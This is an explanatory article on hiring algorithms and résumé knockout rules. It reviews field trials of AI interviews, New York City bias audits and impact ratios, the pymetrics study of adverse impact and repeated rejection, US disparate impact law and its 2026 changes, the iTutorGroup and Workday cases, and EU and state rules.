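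The 37% is a rate for about 800 applicants the algorithm rated highly, so it can't be applied to the other 39,000. The paper is also an unfinished draft that leaves some comparison figures blank. The design suited this company because the company made offers to everyone who met its standard. At an employer with only 10 posts, an offer to one good applicant may mean rejecting another, so the auditor should compare interview scores instead of offers.

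Cowgill's algorithm learned from past data that counted everyone without an offer as a failure, including people who never had an interview. According to Cowgill's theory, it could still improve on the recruiters because their decisions were inconsistent. They sometimes interviewed a kind of person they usually rejected, and some of those people did well. In the theory, an algorithm trained on biased but perfectly consistent decisions can only copy those decisions. A strict knockout rule is perfectly consistent, so an employer that uses one has to make exceptions on purpose if it wants to learn from them.

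### Choosing the applicants it knows least about

A random draw gives every rejected applicant the same chance, although the employer may already know a lot about some kinds of applicant and almost nothing about others. Li and colleagues tested an algorithm that favors the unfamiliar ones. It adds a bonus for uncertainty to each applicant's predicted chance of being hired:

score = predicted chance + 1.96 × uncertainty

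Suppose two applicants each have a predicted chance of 20%. The first resembles hundreds of past interviewees, so the uncertainty is 3 percentage points and the score is about 26. The second has an unusual background, with an uncertainty of 12 points and a score of about 44, and gets the interview. As the company interviews more people with that background, the bonus for uncertainty shrinks. If those interviewees do badly, the algorithm stops choosing people with that background.

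The researchers trained this algorithm and a conventional one on applications from 2016 and 2017, then had both choose among 39,947 later applicants.

| Who chose the interviewees | Interviewees who would take a job at the company | Black or Hispanic interviewees |
|---|---|---|
| Recruiters | 10% | 9.4% |
| Conventional algorithm | 32% | 4.2% |
| Algorithm with an uncertainty bonus | 27% | 24.3% |

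The recruiters' 10% is an observed hiring rate, but the other two rates are estimates because neither algorithm chose anyone for a real interview. When an algorithm picked someone the recruiters had rejected, Li and colleagues estimated the result from similar applicants who were interviewed. This assumes that recruiters saw nothing important that was missing from the data. The assumption is fairly reasonable here because recruiters never met the applicants and mostly saw the same standardized fields. The comparison of strict and lenient recruiters also supports it.

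A further check covered borderline applicants, who got interviews only because they were assigned a lenient recruiter. Of those the exploring algorithm scored in its top half, 8.5% got jobs, compared with 6.3% of those in the bottom half. The gap is in the expected direction but is small enough that it could be due to chance.

Exploration seems to have lowered the hiring rate at first, since the conventional algorithm had the higher rate over the 16 months. By the end the two were about equal, but the estimates are too noisy to show that exploring had helped. The researchers saw no sign that either algorithm had learned much from its own choices in that time. An employer that hires rarely or changes its jobs often might wait a long time to benefit from exploration.

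An applicant counted as a success if the company made an offer and the applicant accepted, so an algorithm could do well by learning the hiring managers' preferences. Only 296 of the nearly 49,000 applicants in the training data had performance ratings. Among the hires with ratings, those whom recruiters would have been most likely to choose were less likely to get a top rating, but this group is too small and selected to establish whether recruiters tend to favor weaker performers.

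### Trials of AI interviews

Employers can also use software to interview more applicants, giving them a chance to show what they can do. Three recent field studies tested AI interviews. In *Voice AI in Firms*, Jabarian and Henkel (2026) compared AI and human interviewers. In *Better Together*, Aka, Palikot and colleagues (2025) ran two experiments on whether AI interviews help recruiters choose finalists. Avery and colleagues compared AI and human scores for the same interviews.

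| Study | What it compared | Main outcome | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jabarian and Henkel | AI or human interviewer | Job offers | 12% more with AI |
| Aka and colleagues, first experiment | Recruiters with or without a report on an AI interview | Finalists passing a human interview | 46% with the report, 29% without |
| Aka and colleagues, second experiment | Hiring with or without an AI interview stage | Finalists passing a human interview | 20 points higher with AI |
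| Avery and colleagues | AI or human scores for the same interviews | Careers a year later | AI scores predicted at least twice as well |

Jabarian and Henkel's trial is by far the largest. It drew on 70,884 applications for 48 postings, all for entry-level customer service jobs in the Philippines, according to ERE's *AI Outperformed Human Interviewers in a New Field Study* (2025). *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026) reports that the researchers randomized 67,056 of them and that the main comparison covers 53,660. Most of the others could choose their interviewer, and about 80% of people given the choice picked the AI. Human recruiters made every hiring decision.

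Chicago Booth Review's *Does AI Beat Humans at Recruiting?* reports that applicants who spoke to the AI were 18% more likely to start the job and 17% more likely to be working there 30 days later. These figures count everyone interviewed, so much of the retention gain comes from more people starting. Jabarian says in Chicago Booth Review's *AI Job Interviews Lead to Better Outcomes* that the retention advantage lasted up to four months and that the two groups of hires were equally productive. He attributes the gains to consistency. Human and AI interviewers both had to cover 14 topics, and the AI did so more reliably, which fits the older evidence in favor of structured interviews.

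Aka and colleagues had far fewer finalists. In their first experiment, 1,108 applicants for four technical jobs completed an AI interview, and the researchers randomly chose which applicants' reports the recruiters would see. The hiring manager who interviewed the finalists didn't know which group they came from. The pass rate rose by 17.5 percentage points, with a 95% interval from about 1 to 34.

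The second experiment began with 34,493 applicants for one junior software job, but its main result depends on 70 finalists. Percentages in the first version of Aka and colleagues' paper imply that 19 of 35 finalists passed in the AI group and 12 of 35 in the other. A difference of seven people could easily be luck, and the interval for the difference in pass rates runs from about −3 to 43 percentage points. Two of the four researchers are affiliated with micro1, which makes the interviewing software. The study has no data on how anyone performed in the job.

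The interviews revealed things that résumés didn't show. In the second experiment, about 21% of the people who completed an interview had listed a required skill, such as JavaScript, that the AI rated "Not Familiar". An independent expert who checked 60 recordings agreed with the AI on 96% of such judgments.

Avery and colleagues found a way to follow people an employer doesn't hire. They advertised three kinds of technology job, received 3,296 applications and rejected nobody based on a résumé score. An AI tool and professional recruiters each scored the 1,019 completed interviews. A year later, the researchers found about 80% of the applicants on LinkedIn. They recorded each person's seniority, whether the person had a new job or role, and whether those who had been unemployed had found work.

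An employer could do the same with its own rejected applicants at little cost, subject to privacy law. But a career elsewhere depends on other employers' screens. If many employers reject people with gaps in employment, those people will have worse careers whether or not they are good workers, and the rule will appear to be right. A new job title is also weak evidence of good work.

Employers also lose qualified people at AI interviews, because many applicants never finish them. In Avery's study, 85% of applicants continued when they only had to confirm their interest, 68% when they had to attend a live online interview, and 40% when they had to record answers alone. Many of the most qualified applicants dropped out too. In Aka's experiments, about three-quarters of those invited didn't complete the AI interview.

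The hypothetical employer's six rules leave 75 of the 200 qualified people. If it replaced the rules with a recorded interview and lost 53% of otherwise willing applicants, as Avery's employer did, about 94 would remain before anyone scored an answer. At the completion rate in Aka's experiments, about 50 would remain. The others would have dropped out by choice, and some may not have wanted the job much, but an employer that counts only the people it rejects will overlook them.

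### Why these trials don't vindicate résumé rules

These trials tested ways of gathering new information about applicants, which a knockout rule doesn't do, so they don't show that knockout rules work, even if a vendor cites them as proof that automated screening does. According to the trial's registration, *Voice AI and Job Interviews* (Henkel and Jabarian, 2025), Jabarian and Henkel randomized only people who had already passed an initial screen. The trial therefore has no results for the people that screen rejected, whatever rules it used.

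According to the first version of Aka's paper, applicants in the second experiment needed at least two years of relevant experience, as well as adequate skill ratings, to pass the AI stage. Nobody can tell from the results whether the experience rule helped, because every finalist from the AI group should have met it. In the comparison group, recruiters relied partly on a keyword-based résumé score, and the finalists they chose did worse. In the first experiment, recruiters who saw the interview reports chose people with lower résumé scores, and more of those people passed. If anything, these results count against screening by keyword.

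The two résumé studies don't test common knockout rules either. Every job in Li and colleagues' data required a bachelor's degree, so the data can't show how people without one would have done. In Cowgill's experiment, the decisions overruled were recruiters' and not those of a fixed rule, although its success with applicants who had never held a job gives some reason to doubt experience requirements. To test such a requirement directly, an employer would have to waive it for randomly chosen applicants and track how those hired perform. None of the five studies did this.

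## What bias audits and employment law require

A bias auditor compares how often a screen passes people of different races and sexes. This comparison doesn't test whether the people who pass would do the job better than the people who fail, and a screen can do well on one measure and badly on the other. An employer may have a bias audit of its hiring software on file without ever having followed up a rejected applicant.

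If 400 of the hypothetical employer's 1,000 applicants are women, and its six rules pass 45 women and 67 men, about 11% of each group passes. A bias auditor would find nothing wrong, even though the screen rejects 125 of the 200 qualified applicants. Choosing 112 applicants at random would look just as fair. Conversely, a criterion can suit the job and still affect groups differently. A requirement to lift 100 pounds, an example from Parsons Behle's *DOJ Issues Opinion Stating EEOC Disparate Impact Guidelines Are Unconstitutional* (2026), rejects more women than men, but a furniture-moving company may have a good reason for it.

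### The impact ratio and New York City's audits

The best-known law on these audits is New York City's Local Law 144, which the city began enforcing in July 2023. An employer that uses an automated tool to screen people for jobs in the city must have an independent auditor test the tool within the year before it is used, publish a summary of the results and notify applicants. The auditor's main figure is the impact ratio:

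impact ratio = a group's selection rate ÷ the selection rate of the group selected most often

If a screen passes 30% of Black applicants and 40% of white applicants, and no group has a pass rate above 40%, the impact ratio for Black applicants is 0.75 (30% divided by 40%). When a tool scores applicants instead of passing or rejecting them, the auditor replaces the pass rate with the share of each group that scored above the median.

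Under the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which federal agencies adopted in 1978, a ratio below four-fifths (0.8) generally counts as evidence of adverse impact, a substantially lower selection rate for one group. A small employer can easily fall below that line by chance. If it passes three of ten men and two of ten women, the ratio is 0.67, but one more woman would have made the rates equal. Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, therefore count a difference as adverse impact only if it is also statistically significant, which they test with:

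z = (s₁ − s₂) ÷ √(p × (1 − p) × (1/n₁ + 1/n₂))

- s₁ and s₂ are the two groups' selection rates.
- n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of applicants in each group.
- p is the selection rate for the two groups together.

A value of z beyond 1.96 in either direction is significant at the usual 5% level. For the ten men and ten women, z is only about 0.5.

Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio. An employer can publish a ratio of 0.5 and keep using the tool, though it may face a claim under other discrimination laws. The audit covers sex, race and ethnicity but not age or disability, and the auditor doesn't have to compare applicants' scores with their later job performance. The city's rules define an automated tool as one in which a computer chooses at least some of the inputs or their weights. A degree requirement that a recruiter typed in seems to fall outside that definition, even if it rejects many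 people.

Even for the tools it covers, the law has had limited effect. Bommasani and colleagues cite research showing that employers decide for themselves whether the law applies to them, so an outsider can't tell whether an employer that has published no audit is breaking it. Fines can reach $1,500 per violation per day (Mills, 2026, *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims*), but a state comptroller's audit in December 2025 found the city's enforcement weak.

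### How pooled figures hide differences

A vendor's audit can also be wrong about group differences if it combines results from different jobs. In this invented example, one tool screens two groups of applicants, X and Y, for two jobs.

| | Group X passed | Group Y passed | Lower impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Job 1 | 20 of 100 (20%) | 160 of 400 (40%) | 0.5, for X |
| Job 2 | 160 of 400 (40%) | 20 of 100 (20%) | 0.5, for Y |
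| Both jobs | 180 of 500 (36%) | 180 of 500 (36%) | 1.0 |

In each job, one group passes half as often as the other, and z is about 3.7, so chance is a poor explanation for the gap. The pooled rates are equal only because each group applied mostly for the job in which it did better. Members of X who applied for job 1 still passed half as often as the other group's applicants.

New York's guidance lets a vendor give an auditor past data from several employers, and the city's sample calculation appears to combine all of it. Bommasani and colleagues recommend measuring each position separately. An employer that receives a vendor's audit should ask for the figures for its own jobs or calculate them itself.

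Testing only the final result of several rules can also hide a difference. Suppose the hypothetical employer's gap rule passes 434 of 600 men (72%) but 216 of 400 women (54%), perhaps because more of the women took time off to raise children. The impact ratio is 0.75 and z is about 6. If the other five rules treat men and women alike, about 75 men and 37 women pass all six. The ratio is still about 0.74, but with so few people left, z falls to 1.6. An auditor who looked only at the final list could reasonably attribute the difference to chance, while one who ran every rule on every application would find that the gap rule caused it.

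### What 4 million applications showed

Bommasani and colleagues, a Stanford-led team, obtained records from the hiring-software vendor pymetrics for December 2018 to December 2022. The records cover about 4.2 million applications from 3.4 million people for 1,746 positions at 156 employers.

Applicants played 12 or 16 online games meant to measure traits such as processing speed and willingness to take risks. For each client, pymetrics trained a model to distinguish at least 50 of the client's current employees in the role from random people in the pymetrics database. The model scored each applicant between 0 and 1 and recommended those above 0.5, which was 58% of applications on average. Employers made the final decisions. The researchers treat a missing recommendation as a rejection, because the average position drew 2,404 applications and few employers could have read the ones that weren't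 recommended.

Across all positions combined, the model recommended 52.5% of Black applicants and 58.3% of white applicants, a ratio of 0.90, which looks acceptable. Researchers at pymetrics had reported similar results. Bommasani and colleagues found different results when they tested each position separately.

| Group | Recommended, all positions pooled | Positions tested | Positions with adverse impact | Share of the group's applications sent to those positions |
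|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 52.5% | 772 | 82 (10.6%) | 25.9% |
| Asian | 53.3% | 883 | 47 (5.3%) | 14.7% |
| Hispanic | 56.8% | 748 | 6 (0.8%) | 1.6% |
| White | 58.3% | 877 | 4 (0.5%) | 0.8% |

Testing hundreds of positions will produce some large differences by chance, so the researchers used a stricter threshold than 1.96 for these counts. At 1.96, the number of positions with adverse impact against Black applicants rises from 82 to 136. Adverse impact by sex was much rarer, affecting women in 17 positions and men in one.

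If the models had recommended Black and Asian applicants at the same rate as the most successful group in each affected position, about 11,500 more applications from Black applicants and 29,300 more from Asian applicants would have gone forward. (Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection* (2026), a summary for general readers, gives the 26% as a share of Black applicants. It is a share of their applications. About 31% of Black applicants applied to at least one affected position.)

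The games didn't ask about race, and pymetrics tried to remove group differences from every model before using it. An outside study funded by pymetrics examined seven models and confirmed that the company had trained them under that constraint. Group differences still appeared once real people applied, so an employer should recalculate the ratios during hiring even if the vendor tested the model beforehand.

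About 60% of applicants did not report their race. Bommasani and colleagues expect this to make their totals too low, partly because they had to leave out positions where fewer than 30 applicants reported their race. People who report it may also differ from those who don't, which could make the ratios too high or too low.

The researchers had no data on job performance, so the study can't show whether the models picked good workers. The training method gives some reason to doubt that they did, because a model trained to separate current employees from random people gets no information about how good employees differ from poor ones. The researchers also couldn't tell whether another model would have served the employers as well with smaller group differences.

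### Rejection by every employer that uses one vendor

The records also let Bommasani and colleagues follow the same person from one employer to another. Among people who applied to four positions, 10% were recommended for none of them. If each position had independently rejected the average 41.8% of applicants, that figure would have been about 3% (0.418⁴). This comparison is rough because some positions were much stricter than others. The researchers also calculated a baseline using each position's actual rejection rate, and more people got no recommendation than that baseline predicts, whatever the number of applications.

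Part of the explanation is that pymetrics kept an applicant's game results on file for 330 days and reused them for each new application in that time. Someone who played badly in March carried the result into every application until the next February. In 42 cases, different employers also used the same model, so an applicant received the same score at each of them.

Bommasani and colleagues compared the pymetrics data with an earlier experiment in which economists sent 83,000 invented applications to 108 large US companies. In that experiment, the share of applicants whom every company ignored was about what independent decisions would produce. The researchers therefore suggest that the excess in the pymetrics data may come from relying on one vendor.

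The comparison is less convincing than it looks because the economists designed their invented applicants to be equally appealing to each employer. Some real applicants are weaker candidates for most of the jobs they apply for. Assessments that measured this with some accuracy would reject the same people repeatedly, even if every employer used a different vendor. Without data on how good the applicants were, nobody can say how much of the repetition comes from the shared vendor and how much from differences between applicants. The researchers acknowledge this limit.

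Few people applied to many positions. About 84% applied to only one, and 522 applied to exactly ten. Of those 522, 4% got no recommendation, which is about 21 people.

Bommasani and colleagues then asked pymetrics to run a random sample of applicants through 495 models, including those for jobs they had never applied for. It produced results for 939 people, each of whom received a recommendation from at least 52 models. Because people don't apply for every job, the researchers also limited each person to models connected to their own applications through other applicants. It then took 25 applications to bring the chance of getting no recommendation below 0.1%, compared with ten if the models' decisions had been independent.

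The pymetrics results may not apply to résumé screening or to today's LLM screeners. But a common knockout rule, such as one against employment gaps, can have a similar effect even if employers don't share a vendor.

### When a US employer must justify a criterion

US law sometimes requires an employer to show that a criterion suits the job. The rule comes from the Supreme Court's 1971 decision in *Griggs v. Duke Power*. Duke Power required applicants for its better jobs to have a high school diploma and pass two aptitude tests. Both requirements excluded far more Black applicants than white ones, and the company had never studied whether either predicted good work. White employees without diplomas, hired before the diploma rule, were doing those jobs satisfactorily. The Court held that such requirements are unlawful unless they relate to job performance, even if the employer did not mean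 to discriminate.

Lawyers call this kind of claim disparate impact, as opposed to disparate treatment, which is intentional discrimination. Congress wrote it into Title VII, the main federal law on employment discrimination, in the Civil Rights Act of 1991. A case has up to three steps:

- The applicant shows that a particular practice, such as a degree requirement, causes a disparate impact.
- The employer must then show that the practice is job-related for the position and consistent with business necessity.
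- If the employer succeeds, the applicant can still win by showing that the employer refused to adopt an alternative that would serve its purpose with less effect on the group.

Under the Uniform Guidelines, an employer could provide evidence for the second step by showing that scores correlate with job performance, that a test is a fair sample of the work, or that the test measures a trait the job depends on. An auditor would use similar methods to check a criterion against the employer's aim.

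The Guidelines require a validity study only if a criterion has adverse impact. In the example with 45 women and 67 men, the employer could keep all six rules without explaining them, as long as the rules also affected other protected groups equally. Discrimination law gives no general protection to qualified people whom a bad rule rejects.

Courts can judge a knockout rule separately from the overall hiring result. In *Connecticut v. Teal* (1982), a state agency let employees compete for promotion only if they passed a written test. About 54% of Black candidates passed, compared with 80% of white candidates. The agency then promoted a larger share of its Black candidates than of its white ones, and argued that the final result was fair. The Supreme Court rejected that defense because the test had still shut out individual Black employees. An employer therefore can't defend a rule that rejects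 one group more often by showing that its final hires are balanced.

### The dispute over the Uniform Guidelines

The federal government is abandoning much of this framework. In February 2026, Andrea Lucas, chair of the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces these laws, asked the Justice Department whether the commission's approach to disparate impact was constitutional. On June 9, the department's Office of Legal Counsel (2026) answered that it was not, and that the Uniform Guidelines rest on an unconstitutional reading of Title VII.

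The opinion's central argument is that the EEOC holds employers liable for unequal results regardless of their likely intent. An employer that fears such liability may choose people by race to make its numbers look right, which is itself discrimination. According to CWC's *DOJ Opinion Letter Questions EEOC Disparate Impact Framework and Uniform Guidelines* (2026), the office would treat unequal results only as evidence that can help "smoke out" intentional discrimination. An employer would only need to show that a practice reasonably serves a valid business purpose, and aptitude tests and background checks would count as job-related unless someone proved otherwise. According to JURIST's *DOJ legal opinion challenges EEOC ‘disparate impact’ policies* (2026), applicants would also have to show that a specific policy caused a specific disparity and that an equally effective alternative exists.

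The office also called the Guidelines' validation process "incomprehensible". According to the National Law Review, validation studies have long made testing programs costly and hard to defend. Small employers also hire too few people for a convincing study.

Lawyers who advise employers have warned them not to read too much into the opinion. Crowell & Moring's *DOJ Guidance Backs Away From Disparate Impact Liability* (2026) says the opinion lacks the force of law, so employers can still lose disparate impact cases. Epstein Becker Green's *The Death of Disparate Impact* likewise says the opinion does not mean the end of disparate impact. An employment lawyer quoted in SHRM's *DOJ Opinion Calls Disparate Impact Theory Unconstitutional* said it marks a significant shift in the government's position but does not change the statute.

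The EEOC has changed direction by adopting an enforcement plan that puts intentional discrimination first. Kalpana Kotagal, the commission's only Democrat, denounced the plan, partly because employers increasingly use AI tools that may contain biases. Software can reject one group more often without anyone intending it, so a regulator that looks mainly for intent will miss many such cases. However, a criterion with a low impact ratio isn't necessarily bad, and an employer that drops a useful criterion merely to improve the ratio may make worse hires.

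The opinion is weakest as a guide to hiring where it presumes that common tests are job-related. Duke Power's aptitude tests were common, and the company couldn't show that they predicted anything. Research on degrees and years of experience also gives little reason to presume that an employer's preferred criterion works.

Federal agencies have acted on the opinion at different speeds. In July, OPM removed these Uniform Guidelines from its regulations through an interim rule that took effect on publication, with 60 days for comments afterward. Federal hiring practices must still be job-related and professionally developed, whether or not a criterion affects groups differently. In this respect, federal agencies face a stricter standard than private employers.

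The EEOC plans to repeal the Guidelines' interpretive rules and recordkeeping requirements separately, according to Seyfarth's *EEOC Identifies Broad Rulemaking Initiative* (2026). Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that the commission sent a proposed repeal to the White House for review in October. Existing requirements stay in force until the commission completes each repeal. Also in October, the commission voted to withdraw its 2012 guidance on criminal-record screening, a common knockout rule, according to Colvin's *EEOC votes to rescind Obama-era conviction and arrest record guidance* (2026).

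The Guidelines' record-keeping rules are the part that matters most to an auditor. Seyfarth points out that these rules, together with the EEOC's annual workforce reports, have been employers' legal basis for collecting applicants' race and sex. Nobody can calculate an impact ratio without that information. In July the commission voted 2–1 to propose ending the workforce reports, which large employers had filed since 1966. *US civil rights agency moves to end demographic data collection* (Olson and Savage, 2026) reports that Lucas argued the reports may encourage stereotyping and discrimination, while Kotagal said that ending them would cripple the commission's ability to protect workers. On December 8 the commission voted 2–1 to end them (NPR, *Trump's EEOC overturns 1966 rule*, 2026). Some states still require similar reports, and New York City's auditors still need the data. An employer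 that wants to keep measuring group differences should get legal advice on how to collect the information, and should keep it away from the people who screen applications.

### An age filter and the Workday case

The EEOC's best-known case about automated screening involved a rule based directly on a protected characteristic, age. The commission alleged that in 2020 iTutorGroup, which hired tutors in the United States to teach English online to students in China, set its application software to reject women aged 55 or over and men aged 60 or over, and that it rejected more than 200 qualified applicants this way. One of them applied with her real date of birth and was rejected immediately. The next day she sent the same application with a more recent date of birth, and the company offered her an interview. iTutorGroup settled in 2023 for $365,000 without admitting wrongdoing.

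Her second application was in effect an altered-résumé test with a single change. Because the rule was written into the software, the case needed no statistics or validity study. Anyone who had listed the software's rules would have found it, but a Local Law 144 audit might have missed it because the law doesn't cover age.

*Mobley v. Workday* is a harder case because the software's effects are in dispute and the vendor says its customers make the decisions. Derek Mobley alleges that Workday's recommendation system discriminates by race, age and disability. He argues that Workday is liable as an agent, not as his prospective employer, according to Law and the Workplace's *AI Bias Lawsuit Against Workday Reaches Next Stage* (2025). A federal court in California let the claims proceed in July 2024. In May 2025 it conditionally allowed applicants aged 40 or over to join the age claim, though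 Mobley had to meet only a low legal standard at that stage, according to Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* (2025).

Workday has since lost two more preliminary rulings. In June 2026, Judge Rita Lin let claims under California law proceed because Workday has its headquarters in the state (Law360, *Workday Can't Knock Calif. Law Claims Out Of AI Bias Suit*). In July, the judge refused to let Workday immediately appeal a ruling that job applicants can bring disparate impact claims under the federal age discrimination law (Law360, *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*). By September, the plaintiffs were seeking a class action (Dayton's BIN 1340, *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action*, 2026).

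Workday answered with two filings on November 10, which Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) describes. It opposed the class action, which it said could include millions of applicants, and asked the judge to break up the age group, which more than 15,000 people have joined. Workday argues that no evidence shows its AI features scored most of those people, and that each customer decides which features to use and whom to reject. It adds that the plaintiffs' expert did not analyze age, because the data contained no ages, and gave no opinion on what caused the rejections.

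One of Workday's arguments is weaker than it sounds because it relies on the accounts of plaintiffs, who joined the lawsuit because employers had turned them down. The company notes that they describe the same outcomes, rejection or silence, at 112 employers that had switched on a challenged feature and at nearly 500 that had not. Only selection rates for all applicants at both kinds of employer would show whether rejection was more common where the feature was on.

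Judge Lin will hear both motions on March 9, 2027. The court has not decided whether the software discriminated against anyone. The plaintiffs would have to show that a feature disadvantaged a protected group before it mattered whether a high match between a résumé and a job posting predicts good work. Much of the argument is now about records. An employer that has saved each applicant's result on every rule could at least say whom its software scored and why any of them failed.

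### European and state rules

The EU AI Act comes closer to requiring a check on whether a screen works. It classes AI systems that filter job applications or evaluate candidates as high-risk. The vendor must state the system's accuracy in the instructions for use. The employer must have competent people oversee the system, monitor its performance, and ensure that any input data the employer controls is relevant to the system's purpose. These duties don't guarantee that anyone compares the system's results with job performance, since a vendor might measure accuracy by how often its model agrees with recruiters. The Act is not meant to cover software that only follows rules written by people, so an ordinary knockout rule probably falls outside it, as it does under New York's definition.

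Lawmakers in the EU and Colorado have been moving the start dates of their AI laws. Bommasani and colleagues, writing in May 2026, gave August 2, 2026 as the start of the EU's duties for high-risk AI systems, but the European Commission had proposed in November 2025 to postpone them to as late as December 2, 2027. Colorado's 2024 AI law would require employers to take reasonable care against algorithmic discrimination and to assess the effects of their hiring systems. The state legislature postponed the law's start from February to June 30, 2026, and then took up a narrower replacement. An employer in either place should confirm which text and date apply before planning an audit.

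According to Mills, a Connecticut law in effect since October 1, 2026 bars employers from using AI as a defense against discrimination claims, so an employer there can't escape responsibility for a bad criterion by saying that the software chose it.

California has two sets of rules. One is its civil rights regulations, which since October 2025 have explicitly applied the state's discrimination law to automated hiring systems. Employers must keep the related records for four years, and a court may consider whether an employer tested its system for bias and how it responded to the results. As under federal law, the employer has to show that a criterion is job-related only if the criterion affects a protected group more than others.

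The state's privacy regulations go further for businesses they cover. From January 1, 2027, a business that lets software replace human judgment in hiring must generally give applicants a way to opt out. The business is exempt if it uses the software only to assess how well people would do the job, and if the software works for that purpose and does not unlawfully discriminate. An employer relying on this exemption would need evidence that the software meets both conditions, and an impact ratio would supply only part of that evidence.
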